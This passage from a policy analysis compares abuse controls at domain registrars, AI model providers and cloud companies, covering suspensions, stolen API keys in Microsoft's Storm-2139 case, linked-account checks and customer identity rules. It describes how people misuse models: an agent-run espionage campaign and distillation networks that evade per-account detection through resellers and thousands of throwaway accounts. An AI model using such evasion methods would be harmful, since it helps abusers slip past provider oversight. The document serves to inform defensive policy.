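| Closing an account | Everything the customer does with that provider | People who use the customer's apps | Suspending the whole name |
| Shutting down a rented machine | Any model, website or other program running on it | Anyone who relies on those programs | Disconnecting a website's server |

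The lighter measures are useful when the provider is unsure whether a customer is abusing the service. It could limit a new account to a few hundred messages while it checks the links in them. This would barely affect a bank preparing a training exercise, while a fraudster would have to wait or go elsewhere. But a series of warnings and partial limits also gives the fraudster time. OpenAI usually allows an organisation seven days of repeated high-risk requests before cutting off access, and a fraudster with a prepared list of phone numbers could finish well before then.

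When a cloud company stops a rented machine, the stored files normally remain, so the company can restart the machine if it has made a mistake, much as a registrar can lift a suspension. Deleting the machine and its storage may destroy passwords stolen from victims, the fraudster's access key and other evidence that the police would want. A duty to shut machines down should therefore provide for preserving what is on them.

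### Messages already delivered

When a registrar suspends one of the 40 names, the link stops working in every message that contains it, including those that arrived the day before. Someone who follows the link that evening sees an error and is not defrauded. Closing the fraudster's model account does not affect those messages. If he generated them in one afternoon, a provider that closed his account the next morning would prevent only the next batch.

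The provider may still be able to help with the first one. His requests contain the links, so the provider could send them to the registrar, which can disable them. That would probably protect more people than closing the account, and it wouldn't need a central register of AI customers because the domain records already show who to contact.

Images are harder to recall because people may have saved and reposted them. If a provider deletes its own copy or bans the person who made the image, the other copies stay online. The Take It Down Act deals with this by requiring the platforms where the copies appear to remove them.

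Closing an account has more effect when an AI agent is still working. An agent breaking into a company's network needs the model to choose each new step, so it stops partway through when it loses access. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, the model did most of the work, so closing the accounts deprived the attackers of the tool they were using, though it could not recover anything they had already copied. A rule for AI providers should therefore require faster action against an agent in the middle of an attack than against an account that has finished writing its messages.

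### Stolen keys and Storm-2139

A criminal with a stolen access key can send requests that appear to come from an honest customer. Closing the customer's whole account would punish the victim, whereas revoking the stolen key shuts out the criminal and lets the customer continue with a new one.

A key is also much easier to replace than a domain name. The florist can't quickly switch to another name, because her customers know the old one and it may be printed on her van. Only a company's own software uses its key. Replacing the key may still interrupt the service, particularly if the company has put it in many programs, but the provider has a better case for acting at once than a registrar has with a hacked website.

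Microsoft dealt with large-scale key theft in a case it calls Storm-2139. In late July 2024, it discovered that someone was using customers' Azure OpenAI keys to generate illicit content, according to ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services*. Microsoft found that the thieves had collected the keys from public websites.

Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) divides the thieves' network into people who created the tools, people who adapted and supplied them, and people who used them, often to make sexual images of celebrities. The network also resold access to the stolen accounts. In an email to Microsoft's lawyers, someone who apparently knew the trade claimed that a single relay for such access had over 3,500 users. Nobody has confirmed that number, but it illustrates why revoking keys one at a time might not be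 enough, since a reseller with a supply of stolen keys can replace each one that stops working.

In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia. The court allowed Microsoft to seize a website that was important to the operation. In a seizure like this, the registry or registrar usually points the domain name to a server controlled by the party that won the order. Microsoft reports that the seizure disrupted the network and that members began blaming one another. In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, from Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

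The domain system helped Microsoft in trying to stop the misuse of an AI model. The network needed a website, which a court could take away even though the people behind it were in several countries. Taking away a website would not have stopped someone who used a stolen key privately and never advertised. The account of the disruption comes from Microsoft, which had an interest in presenting its lawsuit as a success, though it acknowledged that no disruption is complete in one day.

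About five months passed between the discovery and the lawsuit. Microsoft may have revoked the stolen keys long before it sued, but court orders are likely to be a slow way to stop AI misuse. A registrar, by contrast, can suspend a domain name without a court order once it has actionable evidence of phishing.

### One app with thousands of users

Some companies give away subdomains, so thousands of unrelated people have websites under one registered name. If one of them puts up a phishing page, it makes far more sense to report it to the company, which can remove that one customer, than to the registrar, which would have to disable everyone's site.

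A business that builds an app on another company's model is in much the same position. Unless the app sends a code identifying each user, as OpenAI recommends, the model API provider may have to choose between tolerating one user's fraud and cutting off thousands of innocent people.

The provider could instead handle the app as ICANN's registrar handled the dealership. It would send the developer the evidence, set a deadline for removing the user, and restrict or close the account if the developer did nothing. The provider would need a working contact at the app company and some way to identify the user, but no central register.

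But the fraudster could build an app himself and pose as a developer with one bad customer. He would then receive the warning and could use the time to finish his campaign. A registrar can check how old a name is and whether it has a real business behind it. Before giving an app extra time, a model API provider should similarly check how long the account has existed and whether its requests come from many people or only one.

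## Checking other names and accounts held by the same abuser

A fraudster with 40 domain names loses little when a bank's complaint takes down one of them, as long as his registrar can ignore the other 39. The GNSO calls this the "one-at-a-time" approach, and since March 2026 one of its working groups has been writing a rule to end it.

### One report at a time, or one search

How much a search would help depends on how the fraudster uses his domain names. Suppose he sends one batch of messages a day, using a new name for each batch, and the bank reports each name the same day. The registrar suspends a name two days after the report and would need one more day to search the customer's account, where we assume it would find every other name.

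| How registrars respond | Batches he sends | Total days of working links |
|---|---|---|
| They suspend each name when the bank reports it | 40 | 80 |
| One registrar sold him all 40 names and searches his account once | 3 | 5 |
| Four registrars sold him ten names each, and each searches only its own records | 12 | 20 |

Without a search, each of the 40 links works for two days. With a search, he loses all his remaining names on the third day. By then he has sent three batches, whose links worked for two days, two days and one day. In the last row, he uses up one registrar's names before starting on the next registrar's, so he gets three batches out of each.

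These assumptions make the search look more useful than it is. If a fraudster sent all 40 batches on the first afternoon, he would finish before anyone looked at his account, and a search would then help only with names that nobody had reported.

ICANN's researchers found at least one associated name for 56.4% of the malicious domain names in their sample from September 2025, according to CircleID's *ICANN Study Links 56% of Malicious Domains to Related Registrations*. They used only public technical data, such as registration times and the servers that supply each name's address. A registrar could probably find more, because it can also see accounts and payments. But the researchers' method would have caught only 4.6% of the names before the blocklists did, mainly because many registries then sent ICANN their data only once a week.

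The strictest test looked for names registered within five seconds of each other at the same registrar. It found an average of 2.32 further names that were not yet on any blocklist, according to the German newsletter Domain Brief's *Mehr als die Hälfte der gemeldeten Missbrauchsdomains ist mit anderen Domains verbunden*. Many came from one campaign that registered random six-character names, sometimes more than 6,000 in a burst. Without that campaign, the average for names from free blocklists falls from 4.39 to 0.99. Most checks would therefore probably find a handful of new names or none, and a few would find thousands.

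### What the proposal would require

Under the GNSO's initial report of 18 August 2026, a registrar with actionable evidence against one name would have to carry out an associated domain check. An unsupported complaint or a prediction of future abuse would not trigger one. The registrar could start the check before, during or after suspending the first name, but should not let it substantially delay the suspension.

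The registrar would have to make a "reasonable investigation" of information it can access in its normal work, including its customer records, its technical systems and the abuse reports it has received. It would not have to obtain or generate data it can't reasonably access. The effort should be proportionate to the case, so a single crude phishing page might justify checking a few names, while signs of a large campaign might justify checking everything the customer holds.

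The working group let registrars choose which signs of a link between domain names to consider, such as a shared account or naming pattern, and stressed that no single sign settles every case. Some registrars already use such signs and may, for example, look for the same payment card in several accounts or investigate everything a customer bought with a payment that turned out to be fraudulent.

The fraudster bought his names through a reseller, so the registrar may not have his account or card details. The proposal lets a registrar rely on the reseller for that part of the search but keeps the registrar responsible for the result. That should work if the reseller is honest, but one that depends on criminals for its income could reply that it found nothing. The registrar would then have to rely on what it can see itself, such as 40 similar names pointing to one server.

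The registrar's duty is less clear for names that the fraudster is holding in reserve. All 40 names in the example already lead to fake login pages, so an employee who opens the other 39 will find the same proof on each. A more careful fraudster would leave each name empty until he needed it. Under the proposed check, the registrar looks for associated names that "are used for DNS Abuse", and an empty name isn't yet. The registrar could still suspend it under its own terms of service, but ICANN might have no grounds to complain if the registrar didn't. This could matter more in practice than any other detail of the proposal, because the names in reserve are the ones the registrar could find and suspend before they are used for abuse.

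Registrars would have to comply with privacy law, use no more personal data than the check needs, and take care not to link customers just because they share a reseller or a privacy service. They would have to check "promptly", but with no fixed deadline.

Registrars would also need records to show ICANN that they had complied. Without them, ICANN could not tell whether a registrar had checked and found no associated names or had not checked at all. The records might cover when the duty arose, when staff made the check, what information they reviewed, how many associated names they found and what they did about those names. Each registrar would also need a written description of its procedure.

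ICANN would review the policy after two years. The working group advises against judging the policy by the total volume of abuse alone, since many other things affect that figure. It also wants ICANN to collect baseline data for comparison.

### Other registrars and hacked websites

Because each registrar would search only its own records, a fraudster benefits from spreading his domain names across several registrars. The registry that runs a domain ending, such as .com, is better placed to catch him because it can see when names from different registrars were registered at about the same time and use the same servers. But the proposal doesn't require registries to check for this.

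Compromised domains are exempt from this check. If a fake page is on a florist's hacked website, searching her account would intrude on an innocent customer and probably find nothing, since the attacker has no connection to her other domains. The exemption gives fraudsters a reason to claim they were hacked, but that would be hard to believe about a five-day-old domain with nothing on it except a fake bank login page.

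The check doesn't catch an attacker who breaks into the websites of 40 small businesses, because the victims have no customer account in common. If the sites share a host, the host might notice that they all have the same weakness, but the proposal doesn't apply to hosts.

### Deadlines and innocent customers

The ICANN Business Constituency (2026), which represents business users, had asked for much firmer rules in March. It wanted registrars to begin a check within 24 hours of receiving a sound report and to complete it within 24 hours, or in some cases within 6 or 12. Registrars would also have to check a set list of links, including the account, the email address and the payment method, and watch the customer more closely for a period in case they bought more names.

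Some members of the working group also preferred a precise deadline, but most wanted to keep the existing contract's wording, for the same reason that ICANN sets no deadline for suspensions. That reason is weaker here, because looking through a list of names harms nobody if the registrar is careful about what it does next. A deadline for starting the check would have been reasonable.

Registrars object to the vagueness for a different reason, arguing that flexible criteria leave them unable to tell when they have searched enough. webhosting.today's *ICANN meets June 8* (2026) reported this objection before the proposal reached its present form. A company that receives thousands of abuse reports a month would have to check the whole account behind each valid report, not just the reported name. But criminals would also learn what to avoid from a published checklist, which is why the ICANN Business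 Constituency didn't want the rules to set exact thresholds. Examples like those ICANN gave for the 2024 amendments would help honest registrars without revealing much to criminals.

The public comments deal mostly with the danger of linking the wrong people. Those filed by 22 September broadly supported the checks, according to CircleID's *ICANN Commenters Urge Limits on Proposed Domain Abuse Checks*. Fatima Cambronero argued that evidence connecting a second name to a fraud should lead to an investigation of that name but not count as proof that the name is abusive. The group representing internet service providers wanted ICANN to measure false positives and did not want weak signs to be decisive by themselves.

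Some links between names are loose, as shown by a count that Ching Chiao, a business representative, sent to the working group's ICANN mailing list. His team had sorted about 4.3 million names into roughly 1.25 million possible clusters. About 726,000 of those clusters consisted of the same name under several endings. A fraudster might buy names that way, but honest companies also do it to keep impostors from using their brand under .net or .org. A lawyer for the registrar Tucows asked which registrar the names were at, which matters because each registrar would have to check only its own names.

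Cambronero's distinction solves most of this problem. If the registrar checks every associated name but suspends only those with evidence of abuse, an honest owner wrongly linked to an abuser loses a little privacy but keeps their website. Owners would still need a way to contest mistakes, and none of the eight recommendations creates one.

### When the rule might take effect

The working group finished its draft well ahead of the schedule in GAC's June briefing for governments, *DNS Abuse Mitigation*, which projected completion by February 2027. Eleven of the draft's 13 recommendations and pieces of guidance have the group's full consensus. The committee that represents individual internet users objected to the other two, which cover safeguards and the two-year review.

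The group planned to begin reviewing the comments at ICANN's October 2026 meeting in Bali, according to CADE's *ICANN opens public comment on DNS abuse mitigation proposals*. Domain Brief's *Die Regierungen wollen strengere Regeln gegen Missbrauch, bevor neue Endungen online gehen* reports that governments at that meeting asked for the checks to be in force before ICANN adds new domain endings, and suggested that registrars exchange information with one another. The governments did not submit this to ICANN's board as formal advice.

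ICANN At-Large's *At-Large Workspace on DNS Abuse Mitigation PDP 1* (2026) includes a timetable from April that schedules the final report for September 2027. The GNSO's council and ICANN's board would then have to approve it. If they do, it becomes a "consensus policy", which registrars' contracts already oblige them to follow, so another vote like the one in 2023 wouldn't be needed. A second working group will later consider limits on how quickly new customers can buy names in bulk.

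### Repeat offenders under the Digital Services Act

Article 23 of the DSA requires online platforms to suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content, for a reasonable time and after a warning. The platform must consider how many illegal items the user posted, what share of the user's content was illegal, how serious the items were and, where possible, what the user intended. Platforms must also temporarily stop processing notices from people who frequently send manifestly unfounded ones.

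The GNSO's check would begin after one proven case, without the warning that Article 23 requires. This difference makes sense because someone can post an illegal comment on impulse, but copying a bank's login page is deliberate, and a warning would give the fraudster time to use his remaining domain names. Article 23 also doesn't require a search for a suspended user's other accounts, so someone who posts from ten accounts could receive ten separate warnings.

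Like the rules on trusted flaggers, Article 23 doesn't cover most small platforms or any company that only rents out server space. It doesn't cover search engines either, because they aren't online platforms, so the Commission's designation of ChatGPT as a search engine doesn't require OpenAI to apply the article to ChatGPT's users.

### Networks of accounts that copy AI models

Model API providers already look for linked accounts when they are the victims. Distillation, an ordinary technique, means training one AI model on the answers of another, usually a stronger one. American providers forbid customers to use it to build competing models. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the US government and several of these providers have accused Chinese companies of using hundreds of throwaway and resold accounts to copy the providers'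 models.

Anthropic gave much larger numbers in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026). It accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, so a company that judged each account separately might see nothing unusual in any of them.

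These campaigns relied on resellers because Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. The resellers open accounts in bulk. Anthropic described one such network as running more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixing the copying with unrelated requests from its other customers. When Anthropic closed an account, a new one replaced it. The fraudster's spare domain names served the same purpose, though he had to pay for each in advance.

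The figures come from a company accusing its competitors, and outsiders can't check them. Copying a model is also less clearly wrong than robbing bank customers. As Johnson notes, American AI companies face lawsuits from writers and artists who say the companies trained models on their work without paying. But the case is reasonable evidence that a provider with a strong enough reason can connect thousands of accounts without a central register.

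A provider has less reason to look for a customer's other accounts when the customer is committing bank fraud. The provider loses nothing when the fraudster's messages deceive people, and the fraudster pays his bill. A legal duty to search would therefore matter most when the victim is someone other than the provider.

Representatives Pat Harrigan and George Whitesides proposed the bill that Johnson describes, the AI Cyber Defense Act, in October 2026. It would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, to define distillation attacks and write voluntary standards for preventing those that come from Russia, China, Iran or North Korea. The standards could well cover searches for linked accounts, and providers could use the same methods against fraud, but the bill would not require any company to make those searches.

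### What links one account to another

A model API provider can compare accounts by payment card, telephone number, IP address and the content of their requests. If requests from two accounts are for the same text about a locked bank account, with links that follow the same pattern, the accounts probably belong to the same person, even if the payment cards differ.

A cloud compute provider usually can't see the requests, but it can compare payments, the network addresses customers log in from, and the times when accounts start identical machines. It may also be able to see whether customers use the same login key for machines in different accounts.

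| Shared sign | Who can usually see it | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Payment card | Registrar, model API provider or cloud provider, unless a reseller takes the payment | An agency pays for several clients |
| Network address | All three | An office, a university or a service that hides users' addresses |
| Servers that supply names' addresses | Anyone | Thousands of customers use the same hosting company |
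| Nearly identical requests | The company running the model, if it keeps them | Many people use the same app or copy the same prompt |
| Login key on rented machines | The cloud provider, if its system manages the keys | A contractor looks after several clients' machines |

A model provider's evidence is stronger than a registrar's in one respect, because it includes the contents of the requests. If the provider finds the fraudster's second account, it may find his next batch of messages there, including the links, whereas a registrar that finds a domain name with no website in his account can only suspect what it is for.

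Shared cards and network addresses are weaker evidence that accounts belong to one abuser when a reseller is involved, because thousands of unrelated people may be reaching a model through the reseller's accounts. Closing every linked account would cut them all off, a mistake the GNSO also warns registrars about. A provider might still close the whole network because the resale itself broke its rules, but it should not conclude that everyone behind those accounts was copying models or defrauding banks.

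Resale can also divide the signs of abuse between companies. If the fraudster has one account with OpenAI and another with Amazon Bedrock, each company sees only part of his activity, and neither may realise that both accounts belong to the same person.

### Whether providers may warn each other

A provider that closes the fraudster's account could warn other providers to expect him. Some of this sharing already happens. In its report on distillation, Anthropic said that other companies had seen the same actors on their systems, and that it was sharing technical signs with AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities.

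The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced in March 2025 that its members had agreed to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities. The forum concentrates on severe dangers, such as help with biological weapons or major cyberattacks, so the agreement doesn't create a shared list of fraudsters. It also doesn't bind companies outside the group.

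The Global Signal Exchange lets companies in different industries share signs of fraud and has processed hundreds of millions of them, according to Digital Watch's *WS #280 the DNS Trust Horizon Safeguarding Digital Identity*. A model provider could contribute the 40 links from the fraudster's requests. Every domain name is unique, so another provider that found one of those links in its own traffic would know it was the same fraud, without learning anything about the first provider's customer.

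Sharing a customer's details is harder to justify. Under the GDPR, a name, a telephone number and often a network address are personal data. Fraud prevention can count as a legitimate interest, but a company relying on it must still show that the sharing is necessary and that the person's interests don't outweigh that interest. Stricter rules apply to data about criminal offences. A limited warning about a proven fraud might be lawful, but an open-ended blacklist of suspicious customers would be much riskier, and it would also spread one company's mistake to every company that used it.

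Competition law doesn't forbid companies from telling each other about crime. In 2014 the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cybersecurity information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The legal risk is greater if competitors agree to refuse the same customer, because that could amount to a boycott. Companies can reduce that risk by sharing only evidence and deciding separately whether to act on it.

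That precaution matters especially with distillation, because the customers the American companies want to exclude are their competitors. Regulators would have good reason to look more closely at a shared list of rival AI laboratories than at a list of phishing links.

### Searching without a central register

The GNSO's proposed duty could apply to model API and cloud providers almost unchanged, and it would not need a central register. Once a provider had good evidence that an account was being used for fraud, it would have to search its own records for other accounts belonging to the same person, examine each one separately, and keep a note of what it did.

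A register of every AI account would catch a fraudster who used four providers at once, but only if he gave all four the same identity. It would also put the names of millions of honest customers in one place. If providers shared links and other technical signs instead, they would find some of the same fraudsters with far less intrusion.

Someone would still need the power to inspect AI providers' records of these searches, as ICANN could inspect registrars' records. A government could give that power to a regulator, which could use it without having a list of the providers' customers.

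## Screening customers before they are given access

By the time a registrar suspends a fraudster's domain name, he has already bought it and probably used it. A registrar that screens its customers tries to stop him sooner by asking who he is, charging him more or making him wait. The best evidence on whether this works comes from domain registration, because researchers can see where phishers buy their names.

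### Where phishers buy their names

INFERMAL, an ICANN-funded study by Nosyk and colleagues, looks at why phishing domains cluster at certain registrars and under certain top-level domains. The researchers began with about 28,000 domain names that phishers appeared to have bought, from 157 registrars. They had daily data on prices and services for only some of those registrars, so their analysis covers 14,474 names, which 31 registrars sold under 165 top-level domains.

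Most of the 73 features recorded for the sellers concern what a customer pays and gets, including discounts, payment methods and free extras. Others describe the checks before a sale, and two measure how long domain names used for phishing keep working.

The researchers studied the checks by opening accounts and behaving like careless or dishonest customers. They entered an email address with no "@" and a telephone number with too many digits. Only six registrars tested whether a telephone number worked. The researchers also tried to put names such as facebook-login-page in the shopping basket. Two registrars refused, while another automatically suggested that the name would suit "a secure and official login page for Facebook users".

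The researchers then reduced the 73 features to 14 and ran a regression on 1,066 pairs, each made up of one registrar and one ending, such as NameSilo and .top. A regression estimates how the number of malicious names changes with one feature when the others stay the same. Theirs has this form:

expected number of names = e^(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₁₄x₁₄)

Each x is a feature, such as the discount in dollars, and each b is a coefficient estimated from the data. Raising a feature by one multiplies the expected number of malicious names by e^b. The coefficient for discounts is 0.40, and e^0.40 is about 1.49, so each extra dollar of discount goes with 49% more malicious names. Two extra dollars go with 1.49 × 1.49, or about 2.2 times as many.

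Because honest customers also like low prices, a separate regression compared the malicious domain names with about 15,400 legitimate ones to find which features phishers favour more than other buyers do. In the table, "no clear difference" means the gap could easily be due to chance.

| What the seller offers or requires | Malicious names per pair | Compared with honest names |
|---|---|---|
| One dollar more discount | 49% more | Slightly more likely to be malicious |
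| One dollar off the price | About 7% more | No clear difference |
| Free web hosting | 88% more | No clear difference |
| Free DNS service | 205% more | No clear difference |
| API for opening accounts or buying names | 401% more | No clear difference |
| Payment in cryptocurrency | 30% more | No clear difference |
| Payment by bank transfer | 74% fewer | No clear difference |
| Free security certificate | 81% fewer | No clear difference |
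| Email or telephone check before the sale | 70% fewer | No clear difference |
| Restrictions on who may register | 63% fewer | Odds of being malicious 19% lower |

The 49% figure applies to advertised discounts, whereas a one-dollar lower price is associated with only about 7% more malicious names. The study's summary does not clearly distinguish the two, and other writers have quoted the larger figure for any price cut.

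### What the figures can show about cause

Part of the 401% could reflect registrar size, which none of the 14 features measures. A large registrar sells more names of every kind and may also be more likely to offer an API. The comparison with honest names also suggests this, since honest customers went to registrars with APIs too. The 401% therefore doesn't show that a registrar could get rid of four-fifths of its phishers by closing its API.

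The 1,066 pairs also provide less evidence than 1,066 independent observations would. A registrar that has an API normally has it for every domain ending it sells, so the API figure is effectively a comparison of a few dozen companies. NameSilo alone sold 40% of the malicious names. If phishers went there out of habit, their choice would still appear in the regression as an effect of whatever NameSilo offered.

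The result for security certificates calls for caution. Most phishing sites use a certificate, so there is no obvious reason why getting one free would drive phishers away. Only 235 of the malicious names came with that offer, and the few registrars that made it probably differed from the rest in some other way. The 88% for free web hosting calls for similar caution because it is based on 254 names.

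ICANN's *Insights and Clarifications on the INFERMAL Study* (2025) describes the results as correlations and adds that the researchers knew which features each registrar offered, but not which of them each buyer used. For example, a phisher may have bought domain names manually from a registrar that offered an API.

Discounts and restrictions have better support because they stand out in both regressions. The restrictions include requiring an identity document, a local address or membership of a profession. ICANN reports that names registered for phishing cost $4.71 on average and those registered by honest buyers $8.62. The regression shows only that restrictions put off phishers more than honest buyers, so ICANN goes too far in concluding that they did not seem to deter honest buyers. Nosyk and colleagues themselves warn that a stricter process may drive some honest customers away.

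Nosyk and colleagues found that how quickly a registrar suspended names made almost no difference to how many phishers it attracted. They suggest that a phisher can collect enough passwords before even a quick suspension. But they included only names that a registrar or registry disabled within a month, so they compared fast registrars with slightly slower ones. Phishing rose sharply at Trustname, which openly resisted complaints, so some phishers apparently do care how a registrar handles complaints.

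An older case gives better evidence of cause, because the rules changed at a known time. Nosyk and colleagues review research that found spammers moved to other top-level domains after the registry for China's .cn raised its minimum price from 12–15 cents to $10 and began requiring formal documents. The change evidently drove them out of .cn, but we can't tell whether the price or the paperwork did it.

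Requiring identity checks does not guarantee that a top-level domain will have little abuse. ICANN counts China's .cn among the most abused despite its identity checks, while Denmark's .dk also checks identities and has little abuse. How well identities are checked presumably matters more than whether they are checked at all.

### A tenth or a fifth of new names

Interisle (2026) estimates that criminals bought 10% to 20% of new generic domain names in 2025. The estimate starts from the 8.5 million of that year's 85 million new names that were on blocklists by 18 May 2026. Interisle classed about 98% of the blocklisted names as bought for abuse and the rest as hacked.

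The upper figure, 16.8 million names, is much less reliable. It extends ICANN's ratio of missing names to blocklisted ones, which comes from one sample, to the whole market. It also depends on the assumption that every name bought alongside a bad one is bad too.

Dawson of the i2Coalition objected that blocklists measure abuse poorly and suggested that they overstate it. Rose and Aaron, who wrote Interisle's report, replied in CircleID's *What the i2Coalition Article Misses About DNS Abuse* that the lists record abuse that security professionals have observed and protect billions of people. They also argue that the abusive domains the lists miss outnumber the legitimate ones they wrongly include. Rose and Aaron think Dawson focuses too much on responding to abuse after it happens.

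Dawson has a point about suspending individual names, since a florist should not lose her website because it appears on a blocklist. But errors in the lists are unlikely to explain why blocklisted names are spread so unevenly across registrars and top-level domains. Five registrars sold half of all the blocklisted names, and at one registrar 88% of new names ended up on a blocklist. Under .top the share was about 35%, compared with 5% under .com. A few sellers have far more criminal customers than others, and screening would do the most good there.

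Registrars and registries may not want to screen customers. Interisle argues that some of them profit from selling domain names in bulk to criminals, while victims bear the losses. Publishing a criminal's name also does little if sellers don't check who is buying. Interisle found that Funnull, a criminal organisation, kept acquiring domain names after the US government sanctioned it in May 2025.

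### Slowing down new customers

The GNSO's second planned working group will consider new customers' access to registrars' APIs. An API lets a program open accounts and buy names without anyone filling in a form, so limiting a discount to one name per new customer does little to stop someone who can create customer accounts automatically. ICANN reads INFERMAL as suggesting that registrars give API access only to customers they know and have vetted. Some registrars already do something similar. In 2024, GoDaddy restricted parts of its API to customers with a minimum number of names or a paid membership.

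Such a rule would affect the largest campaigns most. Someone who wants 6,000 random domain names needs a program to buy them, but the fraudster could register 40 by hand in an afternoon. He also bought his names through a reseller, which would have long-standing access to the registrar's API, so the rule would not affect him unless it also covered the reseller's new customers.

Article 28 of the European Union's NIS2 Directive, a cybersecurity law adopted in 2022, requires registries and companies that sell domain names to collect accurate registration data, including the registrant's name, email address and telephone number. They must also have procedures for verifying the data and publish those procedures. Unlike ICANN's contracts, the directive covers country-code domains and applies directly to resellers.

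The directive's introductory text says that companies should verify at least one way of contacting the registrant. A fraudster can pass that check with an email account opened the same day. Article 28 also sets no deadline for the check, and ICANN's rules allow it up to 15 days after registration, by which time most phishing campaigns are long over.

Governments had to put the directive into national law by October 2024, but in May 2025 the European Commission was still pressing 19 of them to finish. Even so, a working contact is worth having. It helps the florist more than it hinders the fraudster, because her registrar can reach her when someone hacks her website.

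### The proposal to identify foreign cloud customers

American officials worry about foreign hackers who rent American machines. A hacker in Russia or China who does so gets an American network address and looks like an ordinary domestic customer, and the National Security Agency is not allowed to monitor domestic networks, according to The Record's *Know-your-customer executive order facing stiff opposition from cloud industry*. When investigators find the machine, the hacker can rent another.

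The US Department of Commerce's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (January 2024) proposed requiring every American company that rents out computing infrastructure to have a written programme for identifying customers. The company would collect each customer's name, address, email address, telephone number, method of payment and IP addresses. It would have to verify the identities only of foreign customers and any foreigner who controlled a customer or owned at least 25% of it.

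Companies could choose how to verify customers, with or without documents, as long as their methods gave them a reasonable belief about who the customer was. They would also have to decide in advance what to do when a check failed, such as refusing the account or watching it more closely, and how an honest customer could correct a mistake. They would keep the records for two years after the account closed or was last used, and report to the department every year how often they had failed to verify a customer.

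The weakness is that a company has to know which customers are foreign before it knows whom to verify. A fraudster abroad could give an American address and pay with a stolen American card. The department seems to have recognised this problem, since it asked the public whether the proposed data would be enough to tell foreign customers from domestic ones.

The proposal treats resellers more strictly than ICANN does, which deals with them only through the registrar. An American reseller would have the same duties as the cloud company. A foreign reseller would need its own identification programme, and the cloud company would have to give the department a copy within ten days if asked. The cloud company would have to end the relationship within 30 days of receiving evidence that the reseller had no programme or was not following it.

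Cloud companies would also have to tell the department when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The report would identify the customer and confirm that the training had taken place. The department postponed setting the technical threshold, which it said might depend on the computing power used. A company could not avoid this duty by deliberately ignoring the facts, because doing so counts as "knowledge".

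The strongest part of the proposal would let the Secretary of Commerce bar customers or set conditions for serving them. An order could cover a particular foreigner with a record of using American machines for attacks, or customers from a whole country where many such people operate. It would follow an investigation and consultation with other departments, and would take effect 30 days after publication. ICANN can remove a registrar, but it has no comparable power to forbid all registrars to serve a fraudster.

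Every American cloud company would have to obey the same published order, so the power would not need a central register of customers. But it would depend heavily on identity checks, because a banned customer could regain access under a stolen name unless someone spotted the false identity.

The department's definition of infrastructure covers some domain services, including companies that run the servers supplying domain names' addresses and intermediaries that hide a website's host. It excludes the sale of domain names, on the ground that a registrar provides no computing resources. So the company that answers queries about the fraudster's 40 names might have to verify his identity, but the registrar that sold them would not. Many registrars also answer these queries, and the proposal would apply only to that part of their business.

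The proposal probably doesn't cover model API providers either. Its definition covers services on which customers can run software they choose, whereas a model API customer sends requests to a model that the provider runs. If the fraudster is foreign, the proposal might apply when he rents his server but not when he opens his model account.

Commerce has apparently neither finalised nor withdrawn the proposal. *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order*, in the technology-rule tracker Digital Policy Alert, has listed it as "processing consultation" since comments closed on 29 April 2024. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, in the tracker AGORA, also lists it as proposed and not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025.

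The proposed rule has since lost part of its legal basis. In January 2025, President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which was the source of the reports on AI training and the duties concerning foreign resellers. The identity checks and the power to bar customers come from Trump's own order of 19 January 2021.

Export controls have since given some cloud companies another reason to identify their customers. EconoTimes' *Bitdeer AI Cloud Restricts Access Under U.S. Export Rules* (2026) reports that in December 2026 Bitdeer AI Cloud blocked network addresses from countries under a US arms embargo and tightened its checks on all customers. Users can easily evade an address block through a relay in another country, so the tighter checks are likely to matter more.

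### Checking only the largest users of computing power

A cloud company could avoid most of the paperwork by checking only customers who rent very large amounts of computing power. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed this in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023). They were concerned with the development of the most capable models and borrowed the idea of customer checks from banking.

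Under Egan and Heim's scheme, the US government and industry would set a threshold of computing power high enough to spare ordinary customers, and revise it as technology changed. Cloud companies would verify customers above it, keep records and report high-risk customers to the government. Egan and Heim saw an advantage over restricting chip sales, because a chip is hard to recover once it has been shipped, whereas a cloud company can limit how much computing power a customer rents and cut off access at any time.

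California's legislature passed a version of this in 2024 as part of SB 1047, a bill on the safety of large AI models. It applied when a customer used enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill, which generally meant more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. The company operating the machines would have had to:

- obtain the customer's identity, contact details, means of payment and business purpose
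- assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model
- check the information again before each such use, if the customer came back repeatedly
- keep records of access to the machines, and give records to the state's attorney general on request
- be able to shut down promptly any machines the customer was using to train or run models

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected to regulating models by their size and cost when smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

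That objection is hard to answer for misuse like the fraudster's. He needs only one cheap server and a model that can write a convincing text message, and because he doesn't train models, no threshold based on training would cover him. These schemes make more sense as a way for governments to find out who is building powerful models. So few customers do this that a thorough check on each is affordable.

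### Identity checks at AI companies

Model providers have begun to ask customers for identity documents, though no law like the Commerce proposal requires it. In April 2025 OpenAI started verifying organisations that want to use its advanced models through the API, according to *什么！ChatGPT也要刷脸实名认证了？*, an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. Someone must submit a physical identity document, not a digital one, and each document can verify only one organisation every 90 days.

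That limit would most hinder people who need many accounts. Someone with a single passport would need nearly ten years to verify 40 organisations. The companies that Anthropic accused of copying its models used about 24,000 accounts, and a similar operation against OpenAI's advanced models would need a very large number of identity documents. The fraudster needs only one account, and he could avoid the check by choosing a less advanced model, which would write his messages well enough.

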